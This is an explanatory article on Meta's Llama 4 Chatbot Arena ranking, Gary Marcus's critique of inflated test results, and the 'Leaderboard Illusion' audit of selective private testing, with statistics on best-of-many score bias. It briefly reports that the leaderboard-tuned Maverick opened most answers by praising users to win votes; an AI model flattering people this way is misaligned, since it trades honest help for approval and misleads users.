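# Gary Marcus, "The Leaderboard Illusion" and Llama 4's ranking on Chatbot Arena

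## How Chatbot Arena ranks models, and what Meta submitted for Llama 4

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI chatbots and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a leaderboard of large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT. University researchers started the site in 2023 under the name LMSYS. The organisation that runs it later became LMArena and now calls itself Arena.

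In April 2025 Meta released the Llama 4 family of models and advertised a very high Chatbot Arena score for one of them, Llama 4 Maverick. The score came from a different version of Maverick, which Meta had tuned for chat and did not release. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, used the launch to argue that companies' test results overstate what their models can do. Weeks later Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of how Chatbot Arena treats different companies.

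Meta's critics made three separate allegations: that the company entered a different model from the one it released, that it picked the best of many private scores, and that it trained its models on test questions. Meta itself disclosed, in small print, that the models were different. The allegation about private scores rests on the audit "The Leaderboard Illusion", and Meta flatly denies training on test questions.

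### Battles, votes and scores

A battle begins when a visitor types a prompt on any subject. Two models answer side by side, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before picking the better answer, declaring a tie or choosing "both are bad". The site shows which models wrote the answers only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they asked for comparisons because a large crowd will not apply one marking scheme consistently. They also filter out conversations that name a model or its maker, to keep the voting blind.

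This design appealed to people in early 2025 largely because the alternatives were weak. Most tests of language models were fixed lists of questions, often multiple choice. If the questions appear in a model's training data, its score rises even though its ability hasn't improved, a problem known as test-set contamination. Visitors to Chatbot Arena bring new questions every day, and these are closer to what people ask chatbots in ordinary use. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, explained the site's standing in The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) by saying that "all of the other ones suck." By that spring, LMArena (2025) counted more than three million votes and over 400 public models. Even critics of the site, Singh and colleagues, call it the de facto standard for comparing models, with enormous influence on the press, the industry and academic research.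 Developers also looked at such rankings when choosing a model to build on, so a high rank was worth money as well as publicity.

To get from votes to a ranking, LMArena could simply count the share of battles each model wins. But a model that had mostly met weak opponents would then look strong. LMArena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sports and online gaming. It gives every chatbot one number, the Arena score, and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the gap between their numbers. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

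P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

The fitting procedure finds the set of scores under which the recorded votes would have been most probable.

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so A should win about 64% of the battles that produce a winner. A lead of 50 points gives about 57%, and a lead of 11 points gives about 52%, an advantage no individual user would notice. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one.

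Only the differences between models' scores matter. Arena multiplies the fitted values by 400 and adds 1000 so that they resemble chess ratings, a step it describes as "purely cosmetic". LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) initially used the Elo system, which comes from chess and adjusts two players' ratings after each match. The organisers later moved to the Bradley-Terry model because it gives better statistical estimates, but Meta and much of the press still called the scores "Elo" in 2025.

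Every score has a margin of error. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model goes on the leaderboard. By a rough calculation, 1,000 decisive votes against equally strong opponents give a model's win rate to within about 3 percentage points either way, which is about 22 points of Arena score. Models typically collect more votes than that, so their margins are smaller. The ranks partly account for this uncertainty. Under the rule in Chiang and colleagues' paper, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole margin of error lies above its own, so models too close to separate can share a rank.

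Several of the assumptions behind these scores matter for the dispute. One is unbiased sampling, which means that the results behind a score must fairly represent how the model performs. LMArena shows the best and newest models more often, but it adjusts for this by giving less weight to votes from pairs that it shows often. The weighting cannot correct for a company looking at several scores and publishing the highest, because the company makes that choice after the votes are in.

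The comparisons also have to connect every pair of models, either directly or through a chain of battles with other models. If A tends to beat B, and B tends to beat C, the method can rank A above C without a direct battle between them, assuming that preferences are transitive. If two groups of models had no battles linking them, a difference in score between the groups would be meaningless. When LMArena retires a model, it removes some potential links.

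The ranking method also assumes stable conditions. It gives each model a single number, so a vote from 2023 and a vote from 2025 count as two measurements of the same thing. This causes errors if visitors start asking different kinds of questions after older models have left the site, because those models are never tested on them. The evidence about the voters themselves is fairly reassuring. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters became harsher, and the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, so rising standards did not by themselves change the models' order. The study ends eight months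 before Llama 4, and it does not test how the rankings change when models leave the site.

### The Llama 4 launch

Meta released two Llama 4 models on Saturday 5 April 2025, the smaller Scout and the mid-sized Maverick. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Meta needed a success. The Verge, citing The Information, reported that the company had repeatedly postponed the launch because the model fell short of internal expectations. In the meantime, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released an open-weight model that drew a lot of attention.

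Meta claimed in its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), that Maverick offered the best performance for its cost in its class. With that claim, it cited an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That score ranked second, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Those four words were the only hint in the body of the post that the model with the score was not the one people could download. Small print in Meta's materials described the entry as "optimized for conversationality", as TechCrunch first reported, and the name on the leaderboard was Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. So Meta did disclose the substitution on the day of the launch, and Fortune (2026) is a little unfair to say that the company "later admitted" to it. Still, very few readers would have worked it out. Willison, who follows these releases closely, told The Verge that the second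 place had really impressed him and that he was kicking himself for not reading the small print. He called the score "completely worthless to me", since he could not use the model that had earned it.

People who tried both versions quickly noticed the difference. In Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert described the experimental Maverick's character as "juvenile", but found the released Maverick "quite smart" and its tone reasonable. Users found that the released version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on Chatbot Arena, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. One reader of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had a similar impression of the Arena version, remarking that nearly all of its answers there opened by praising the user.

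LMArena responded on 8 April in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. It published the results of more than 2,000 battles and promised to add the released version of Maverick to the site. It blamed Meta, whose reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". According to LMArena, Meta should have made it clearer that the model it had submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also said it was updating its leaderboard policies.

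In the battles, as users had noticed, the experimental Maverick consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena's style control setting tries to separate an answer's content from its presentation by adjusting for length and formatting. With it on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth. Length and formatting therefore account for some of its success, but fifth is still a very high place. Either the tuning had improved the content of the answers in ways that voters valued, or it won votes through qualities the adjustment does not capture, such as warmth and praise. The ranks alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

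It is unclear whether Meta broke LMArena's rules. The Verge wrote that the submission was not explicitly against them, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* likewise found no specific ban on custom versions. But in its later reply to the audit by Singh and colleagues, LMArena wrote that its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models, and that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. If so, the experimental Maverick should not have been on the public leaderboard, and LMArena shares the responsibility because it put the model there. The surviving copy of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* restricts the leaderboard to public models, but it includes changes from mid-2025, so it does not establish how the rule was worded in April.

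Arena's rules are now less open to interpretation. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena will list a model before its general release only if the company confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. A company that did what Meta did in 2025 would therefore have to make a false statement in writing. If the two models turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

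The released Maverick reached the leaderboard within days. On 12 April The Decoder found it in 32nd place.

It is easy to read too much into a fall from 2nd to 32nd place. The Decoder cautioned that the differences in score between models were often marginal, and pointed out that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Where many models have similar scores, a few points can move a model several places. But if the 32nd place came from the ranking rule in Chiang and colleagues' paper, then 31 models outscored the released Maverick by more than the margin of error. The rank is decent evidence that many models did better with voters, but the scores are needed to judge how much better.

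### Meta's explanation

Meta first responded that nothing unusual had happened. Its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge, "We experiment with all types of custom variants," and described the experimental Maverick as a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena". Gabriel added that Meta had now released its open version. These comments don't explain why the launch post advertised the released model with the experimental version's score.

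In an interview published on 29 April, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that Maverick was by then only 35th on Chatbot Arena. Zuckerberg replied that such tests tend to cover a narrow set of uses that differ from what ordinary people do with Meta's products, and that optimising too much for them had "led us astray". He thought many of them were "quite easily gameable", and cited Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a great model that was nowhere near the top. He said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", but the released version had "no tuning for that at all" and so ranked lower.

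Zuckerberg confirmed that the high rank came from tuning aimed at the leaderboard, that the model people could download had not received that tuning, and that the work had not been hard. On the separate question of how many attempts it took, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta variants on the site in the run-up to the launch. Zuckerberg's statement is very direct testimony that a capable company can raise its Arena score at will, although he had an obvious interest in playing down a ranking in which his model was doing badly.

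He was defending the released Maverick. If a high rank mostly reflects tuning for the site, a low rank may reflect only a lack of such tuning, and 35th place is weak evidence of the model's quality. This argument has some merit, and Lambert's preference for the released version's manner supports it. But "no tuning for that at all" can only mean no tuning for Chatbot Arena in particular. In the launch post, Meta described training Maverick to balance reasoning, image understanding and conversation, and recommended it for "general assistant and chat use cases". Chatbot Arena voters were therefore judging the released Maverick on something close to its intended use.

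If the Arena score is as easy to raise as Zuckerberg said in Meta's defence, then Maverick's score of 1417 was never good evidence of its quality, though Meta had advertised it as such three weeks earlier.

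## Marcus's argument that test results overstate capability, and Meta's reply

Gary Marcus is an emeritus professor at New York University who has written six books about AI and cognitive science and founded a start-up that Uber bought. He has argued for years that large language models reason unreliably and that making them bigger will not fix this.

### The case Marcus made in April 2025

Marcus responded to Llama 4 in two newsletter posts. He opened the main one, *Deep Learning, Deep Scandal*, with the leading companies' failure to build what he called a "GPT-5 level" model, one a full generation better than OpenAI's GPT-4. By his count, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and now Meta had all tried and failed. He did not hold the failure itself against Meta, which had bet that a model's size and the amount of its training data determine how well it performs. "Meta did an experiment, and the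 experiment didn't work; that's science," he wrote.

Marcus also said that the companies had spent huge sums on this idea and now appeared to be making "dodgy choices" to keep its failure from becoming obvious. He accused well-known commentators of going along with them, naming Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, who host the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, and the economist Tyler Cowen. As far as he knew, none of them had publicly asked whether test questions had leaked into training data. He said they had also not accounted for the failures in their forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and that they mostly got those forecasts from companies with money at stake.

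Marcus was not neutral either. Newton had already published an essay attacking AI sceptics, particularly Marcus, who replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. Marcus's second Llama 4 post, *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason* (2025), ends with a notice that he is looking for investors in alternative approaches to AI. None of this makes him wrong, but readers should allow for it, as he asks them to allow for Meta's interests.

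That second post contains his main evidence that progress had stalled. He quoted the machine-learning writer Andriy Burkov, who concluded that "model and data size scaling are over." Burkov said Llama 4 proved that 30 trillion tokens of training text and 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) do not make a "non-reasoning model" better than smaller reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

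Burkov's comparison does not by itself support Marcus's conclusion that language models "are not the way". If smaller reasoning models were beating a giant conventional one, then making language models bigger had run into trouble, but training them to reason was working. Marcus also cited a study by Mahdavi and colleagues, who found that models fell far short on Olympiad-level mathematics and often reached correct answers through shortcuts. The study covered the models of early 2025 and did not show how quickly later ones would improve.

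Many researchers already shared Marcus's complaint about the tests. Two months before Llama 4, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies from the previous decade on the weaknesses of benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. These weaknesses include contaminated data, misaligned incentives and gaming of results. Marcus added the link between inflated scores and stalled progress.

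### The rumour that Meta trained on test questions

The scandal in Marcus's title was an accusation of cheating unrelated to Chatbot Arena, which neither post mentions in its text. Both posts came out before Singh and colleagues published their audit, so they shouldn't count as support for its findings.

According to Fast Feed's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against 'reports of mixed quality,' blames bugs*, the accusation came from an anonymous writer, allegedly a Meta employee, on the Chinese-language forum 1point3acres. In the translation in FastML's *Llama 4 smells bad*, the writer says Meta's leadership "suggested blending test sets from various benchmarks" into post-training, the late stage of training in which developers shape how a model behaves. The aim was to hit performance targets by the end of April. The writer claimed to have resigned over it and to have asked Meta to leave their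 name off the Llama 4 technical report.

If true, this would be test-set contamination, which is more serious than the Arena submission because it would have made the released models' own test results unreliable. But in the passage, the anonymous writer says that managers suggested the practice and doesn't describe anyone carrying it out.

Marcus wrote that the rumour sounded "pretty plausible" but that he could not directly attest to it. One of the two pieces of corroboration he offered was that people who tried Llama 4 were disappointed. Contamination could lead to that disappointment, but so could a mediocre model or a faulty installation.

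The other was Joelle Pineau's departure. The anonymous writer had claimed that Meta's "VP of AI" resigned for the same reason, and Marcus reported that this part "checks out". Pineau was Meta's vice-president of AI research and led FAIR, its fundamental research laboratory. A separate generative AI group built Llama 4. Marcus had long admired her work on making machine-learning results reproducible, and he thought the alleged cheating would have violated her values.

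Pineau announced her departure on 1 April 2025, four days before the release. Anyone inventing a story about Meta the following week could have included it, so this correct detail adds almost no support to the rumour. Evidence of her reasons would have helped, but Marcus had none. The claim is weaker still in the translation in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, where the anonymous writer has only "heard" why the vice-president left. FastML's own verdict on the post was "Maybe it's bait."

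### Meta's denial

Ahmad Al-Dahle, who headed generative AI at Meta, replied on 7 April, denying that Meta had trained on test sets. The claim was "simply not true and we would never do that", he wrote in a statement that VentureBeat reproduced in *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*. He attributed the uneven quality to the speed of the launch, saying that Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready and that outside companies hosting them would need several days to get their installations working properly.

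Independent experience gives this explanation some support. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison (2025) describes asking a Llama 4 model to summarize a long online discussion. The model repeated "The reason" until it ran out of space, and he suspected that the service had routed him to a broken copy. When he later sent the prompt through a different host, the model followed his instructions, although its answer was very short.

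Faulty hosting can explain why the same model behaved differently on different services, but it has no bearing on what Meta put into the training data, which the company did not publish. On contamination, readers had only an anonymous accusation and a categorical denial from a named executive with an obvious interest. That is too little to conclude that the accusation was true, and Marcus's corroboration adds little.

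### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

In his post on Llama 4, Marcus also brought up an earlier, better-documented dispute. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems built by the research organisation Epoch AI. Earlier models had scored less than 2%. Meyer (2025) reported in *'Manipulative and disgraceful'* that OpenAI had paid for the work, and that its contract had kept Epoch from disclosing this before the o3 announcement.

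Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. He said a verbal agreement barred the company from training on them. Epoch had also held back a set of problems that OpenAI had never seen, to verify results independently. Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and asked OpenAI to say whether it had trained on the material, directly or indirectly.

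In this case, Epoch itself confirmed that OpenAI had access to the problems and that this had been concealed. That is a good reason to doubt a company's own announcement, but it does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems. The held-back set was a sensible safeguard because a model that had memorised answers should do markedly worse on problems its developer had never seen. In his Llama 4 post, Marcus pointed to a similar check, in which researchers gave several well-known models a mathematics exam within hours of its release and the models did badly. That result is stronger evidence for his general claim than anything in the rumour about Meta, although it concerned other systems.

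### LeCun's account of the Llama 4 results

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

Suppose one version of a model scores 80 on a mathematics test and 60 on a chat test, and another version scores 60 and 80. A company that advertises 80 on both has described a model that does not exist, even though each score is genuine. If the company had instead trained a model on the mathematics test's questions, the 80 itself would not be a genuine measure of the model's ability. LeCun described the first practice, so his statement supports the charge that Meta presented its results misleadingly. It does not support the contamination charge, so he and Al-Dahle could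 both be telling the truth.

LeCun's wording suggests that the practice went beyond Chatbot Arena, the only test for which Meta had disclosed a substitution, but he named no other test in the quoted remarks. He may also have been speaking from second-hand knowledge. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was leaving to start a company built on a rival approach, and he considers language models a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence. Still, he was one of Meta's most senior scientists, and his account fits Zuckerberg's admission that a version of Maverick had been easy to tune for the top of the leaderboard.

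He added that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. That account fits poorly with Meta's public position in April that nothing unusual had happened, although a weak model could have angered Zuckerberg as much as the way his staff had advertised it.

### Progress since April 2025

Marcus conflated the claim that test scores overstate what models can do with the claim that progress was running out. The first can be true without the second. If companies inflated every score by ten points, the gains from year to year would be the same. To fake continuing progress, they would have to inflate the scores more each year. A company could do that on a particular test for a while, so the most useful evidence is work whose value does not depend on a score.

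Much of it now comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published a broad range of new results from an unreleased model. In November Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #196*.

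The faults at issue in the Llama 4 affair cannot produce such a proof. No training data contained the answer, because nobody had one. A company that reports its highest score from a thousand tries at a multiple-choice test benefits from luck, but a proof that Lean accepts is correct even if the other 999 attempts failed. Those failures matter for how much the method costs and how often it works. A proof from an unreleased model is also valid, though it is weak evidence about the product customers can buy.

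Systems built on language models did not stall soon after April 2025, so anyone who read Marcus then as predicting that they would was badly misled. His narrower claim, that making models larger and training them on more data would by itself bring diminishing returns, has held up better, and he has since moved towards it.

### How Marcus argues now

In May 2026 Marcus criticised a graph from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times human engineers on software tasks and runs models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to task length and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This was about sixteen hours for Anthropic's Mythos. It had been 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in the same month as Llama 4, according to figures that the forum user tdko collected in *tdko's Shortform*. That is roughly a tenfold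 increase in about a year.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus questioned what people were inferring from the graph, not the measurement itself. He called Mythos "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors", but pointed out that the graph covers only software, does not show how the gains came about, and uses a 50% success rate, which is a low standard for anyone who needs dependable work. He also warned against assuming that a trend will continue because it has so far, since a baby that doubles its weight in four months does not keep doubling it until college.

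Marcus's point about success rates is a good one. In tdko's figures, OpenAI's GPT-5 could handle tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, less than a fifth as long. But a stricter standard lowers the whole curve, and Marcus observed that the 80% version has the same general shape. His objection therefore bears on how much one can delegate to a model today, and much less on whether models are improving. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that METR used contrived tasks and timed a sample of people that was too small and biased. This also bears much less on whether models are improving, because errors in the human times would affect every model on the graph.

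*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, supports Marcus on reliability. It tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and groups of four related prompts. Most of that drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions all right only about 89% of the time. But errors compound in the same way in any job with many steps, and single-attempt scores don't show this.

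Marcus attributes the recent gains to developers surrounding language models with symbolic tools, meaning rule-based software such as code interpreters and proof checkers. He feels vindicated because he has long argued for combining neural networks with such tools. He may be right about the cause, but it makes little difference for judging capability, because a system that finds a proof with the help of the proof checker Lean has still found the proof. The leading companies are also no longer testing bare language models, which he said would hit a wall, at the frontier.

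He has also raised the standard he wants AI to meet. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus respond to an essay in Nature that claimed AI already has human-level intelligence. They define general intelligence as flexible, reliable competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and argue that no collection of test scores can establish it, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons, for example, can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, including ones they have never seen, but nobody credits them with abstract thought.

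They also apply this to mathematics, writing that AI proofs of some problems posed by Paul Erdős mostly reflect fast search and recombination of known techniques, and that some of those problems had stayed open because they were obscure. This caution was reasonable when they wrote it, but obscurity cannot explain why the Riemann hypothesis stayed open, since generations of mathematicians tried to prove it. The suggestion about recombination is harder to test, partly because much human mathematics also recombines known techniques.

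When OpenAI published its results that October, Marcus objected in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that the company had not described its procedure or the model's design, training or failure rate. Without these, he argued, nobody could tell whether the system was "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of Lean in a field where computers can check the answers. This position is much stronger than the one he took on Llama 4 because it doesn't rely on rumour, it accepts that the results may be important, and OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing more.

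The complaint also applies outside mathematics. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, notes that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 would look like the best model for coding agents, ahead of GPT-6, if judged only by published scores. Companies publish these scores with so little detail about prompts, tools and methods that two scores may not be comparable.

By 13 November 2026, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus was basing much of his case on money. He acknowledged that "there is an argument that things are improving", but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions that companies are investing. That is a serious question, but it is separate from whether the test results were real.

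### Hardt on what benchmarks can show

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, agrees with much of this criticism. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", a phrase quoted in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In his essay for the institute, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he grants that benchmarks invite gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do. But he argues that competition over benchmarks has been the main way the field advances, so anyone who accepts that the progress is real must accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked.

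His explanation is that models' rankings carry over from one test to another far better than their scores do. Researchers built an image collection called ImageNot, similar in size to the ImageNet test but otherwise as different as possible. When they retrained the leading models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. Accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar collections.

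Hardt thinks that this stability has weakened, which is a problem for Chatbot Arena and every other ranking of language models. The older models all learned from the same training set, but today's learn from vast collections of web text that outsiders cannot inspect, and some have seen much more material resembling a given test than others have. A worse model may rank higher because it "crammed better for the test". In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) propose giving every model the same practice on a test's subject matter before scoring the models. Rankings from different tests then agree more closely.

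Cramming of this sort, in which a model trains on material that resembles a test, is different from contamination, in which it trains on the test itself. Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained on test sets, but his denial did not cover training on similar material, which can also make a weaker model score higher than a better one.

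## Choosing the best of many private tests, and LMArena's reply

A company can raise its Chatbot Arena score without training for the site by entering several versions of a model under code names, seeing how each one does, and publishing only the best score. This practice, called selective submission, is the first charge in "The Leaderboard Illusion". Singh and colleagues drew on records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers (the companies and laboratories that enter models) between January 2024 and April 2025.

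Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, an AI company whose Command and Aya models compete on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this and explains how the audit began. In late 2024 the Cohere researchers thought the site was showing their Aya Expanse model too rarely. They asked the organisers about it that November, and learned in those discussions that some companies were privately testing several versions of a model. The researchers therefore had a grievance against the site before they had much data. But the paper lists the code name of each private model it counted and the number of answers behind each attribution, and it invites companies to correct any mistakes.

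### Counting the private variants

A private variant appears in battles under a name such as "kronus" or "goose". LMArena seems to remove those battles from the data it releases, so the auditors had to collect their own. From January to March 2025, their script recorded 5,864 battles on the site, about 150 a day. It asked the two models "Who are you?", then asked a trivial question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. LMArena filters out conversations like these, so they should not have affected the rankings.

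The auditors found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard. Most other companies had one or two, and academic labs had none. The auditors found 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that read images, bringing Meta's total to 43. They could not identify the makers of another 14 models.

What a model says about its origin is unreliable evidence. Some of LMArena's experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and the auditors had to reassign them by hand. Llama is a particular problem because anyone can build on it, and Nvidia's two variants also mentioned Llama in their answers. Seven of Meta's 27 variants, named "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7", were attributed to Meta on the basis of one to four answers each. Without them Meta would still have 20, twice as many as Google. The paper is also inconsistent about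 dates. It states in places that Meta tested all 27 in March alone, but its tables list the variant "frost" in battles on 17 February.

LMArena knows the true numbers, and its point-by-point reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, did not dispute Meta's 27. LMArena objected that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This is less damaging than it sounds, because Cohere had done no private testing before the audit and entered variants partly to measure the benefit. But the comparison does show that "The Leaderboard Illusion" overstates its case when it names OpenAI among the companies that benefited from "extensive private testing". The auditors found only three OpenAI variants, one of them on the vision leaderboard.

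"The Leaderboard Illusion" suggests that companies were testing multiple private variants before the period its data cover. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on 20 November and regained it the next day with another version of Gemini. The paper argues that no company develops a new leading model in a week, so Google was probably testing several at once. This is plausible, but the paper had no count of private variants for 2024.

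"The Leaderboard Illusion" does not report the private scores, which LMArena shares only with the company concerned. Outsiders therefore do not know whether the experimental Maverick scored highest of Meta's 27 privately tested models, or how many of the 27 were versions of Maverick, since Meta was also preparing Scout. The paper shows that Meta could choose its best score. It is reasonable to infer that Meta did so, given how prominently it advertised the result, but the paper does not prove it.

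### Why the best score is too high

Suppose a company enters two identical copies of a model whose true Arena score is 1300. Different visitors vote on each copy, using different prompts, so the measured scores differ by chance, perhaps coming out at 1294 and 1307. If the company entered only one copy, chance would be as likely to lower its score as to raise it, and the score would be right on average. If the company enters two and publishes the higher score, it keeps the luckier result, so the published score is too high on average. This selection bias occurs even though nobody rigged a vote and neither copy is better than the other.

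The boost from picking the highest score depends on the number of copies and how noisy each score is. Suppose the scores have a standard error of 10 points, meaning they are typically off by about that much, which takes roughly 1,200 votes per copy. The highest score will then be about 6 points too high on average with two copies, 15 with 10 copies, and 20 with 27 copies. A lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of the battles that produce a winner. Collecting more votes shrinks the error, but halving it takes four times as many.

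The table shows how many points too high the best score is on average, if the scores follow a normal distribution:

| Identical copies tested | About 1,200 votes each | 2,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| 27 | 20 | 16 | 13 |
| 50 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

Companies usually finish development with several candidates that differ in their late training, so they rarely test identical copies. Some candidates really are better than others at winning votes, and those differences persist however many people vote. A lead that comes from luck tends to fade as more people vote, because new votes are as likely to be unlucky as lucky.

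In an appendix, "The Leaderboard Illusion" calculates both cases for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. If the variants are identical, the best score is 17.7 points too high. If their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best score is about 56 points above the average variant. Both figures come from an approximation that overestimates, and the exact averages are about 14 and 47 points. About 43 of those 47 points are a real advantage with Arena voters, and about 4 are luck. The paper calls the whole gain bias, which is misleading if the company releases the winning variant.

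LMArena made much the same objection. By its own analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points, and this gain fades to zero as new votes come in. It argued that any larger gain must come from "substantial model improvements". Its estimate of the gain from luck is about right. The table gives 14 points, and the auditors' own figure for identical copies is not far above 11. "Improvements" is the wrong word for the gain beyond luck, since picking the best of 50 candidates improves none of them, but users do get a better model than if the company had picked at random. In an earlier statement, reported by The Decoder, LMArena said that if private testing helps companies suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

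LMArena's defence works only if the company releases the variant that won, and Meta did not release the experimental Maverick. The boost from luck also fades too late to affect a launch. Companies advertise their scores on the first day, when most or all of the votes may come from the private test. At the time, LMArena published a score once a model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing. If Meta had tested 27 identical variants with 2,000 votes each, luck would have added about 16 points to the best score on average. Another 2,000 votes for that variant, pooled with the old ones, would have halved the boost to about 8 points.

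Meta's variants presumably differed, in which case luck contributed less. So luck was probably a minor part of the experimental Maverick's score of 1417, and the tuning Zuckerberg described was the major part. But a few points can matter at the top of the table. Huang, Shen and colleagues found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings* that removing 0.003% of the battles could change which model came first.

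### The disputed 100 points

The argument over the size of the effect began with a plot in the original version of "The Leaderboard Illusion". According to LMArena, the plot showed the highest of a set of scores drawn at random from a bell curve centred on 1200. A wider curve gives a larger gain, and LMArena complained that the width was "arbitrarily chosen" and had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena.

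The revised version of "The Leaderboard Illusion", dated 12 May 2025, describes a better simulation, which generates battles, fits scores to them with the Bradley-Terry model and repeats this for up to 50 variants. Testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points. However, a summary box in the same version still gives a gain of about 100 points for just 10 variants. One simulation cannot produce both results, because testing fewer variants cannot produce a larger gain. The 100-point figure matches the claim LMArena had criticized, so it is probably left over from the original version. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither its abstract there nor the text of the slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues gives either figure.

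LMArena's criticism still applies in part to the 50-point gain. A company can gain that much from 20 tries only if its variants' true scores have a standard deviation of at least 20 points. The auditors assumed such a spread and did not measure it across any company's variants.

Another of their simulations shows a problem that doesn't depend on the exact number. It compares two families of models, one slightly weaker on average. If the company with the weaker family tests several variants and publishes the best, while its rival submits only one, the weaker family can rank higher. The published model may well be the better of the two, but its rank partly reflects how many tries the company had, so the ranking no longer shows which company generally builds better models.

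### Two tests on the live site

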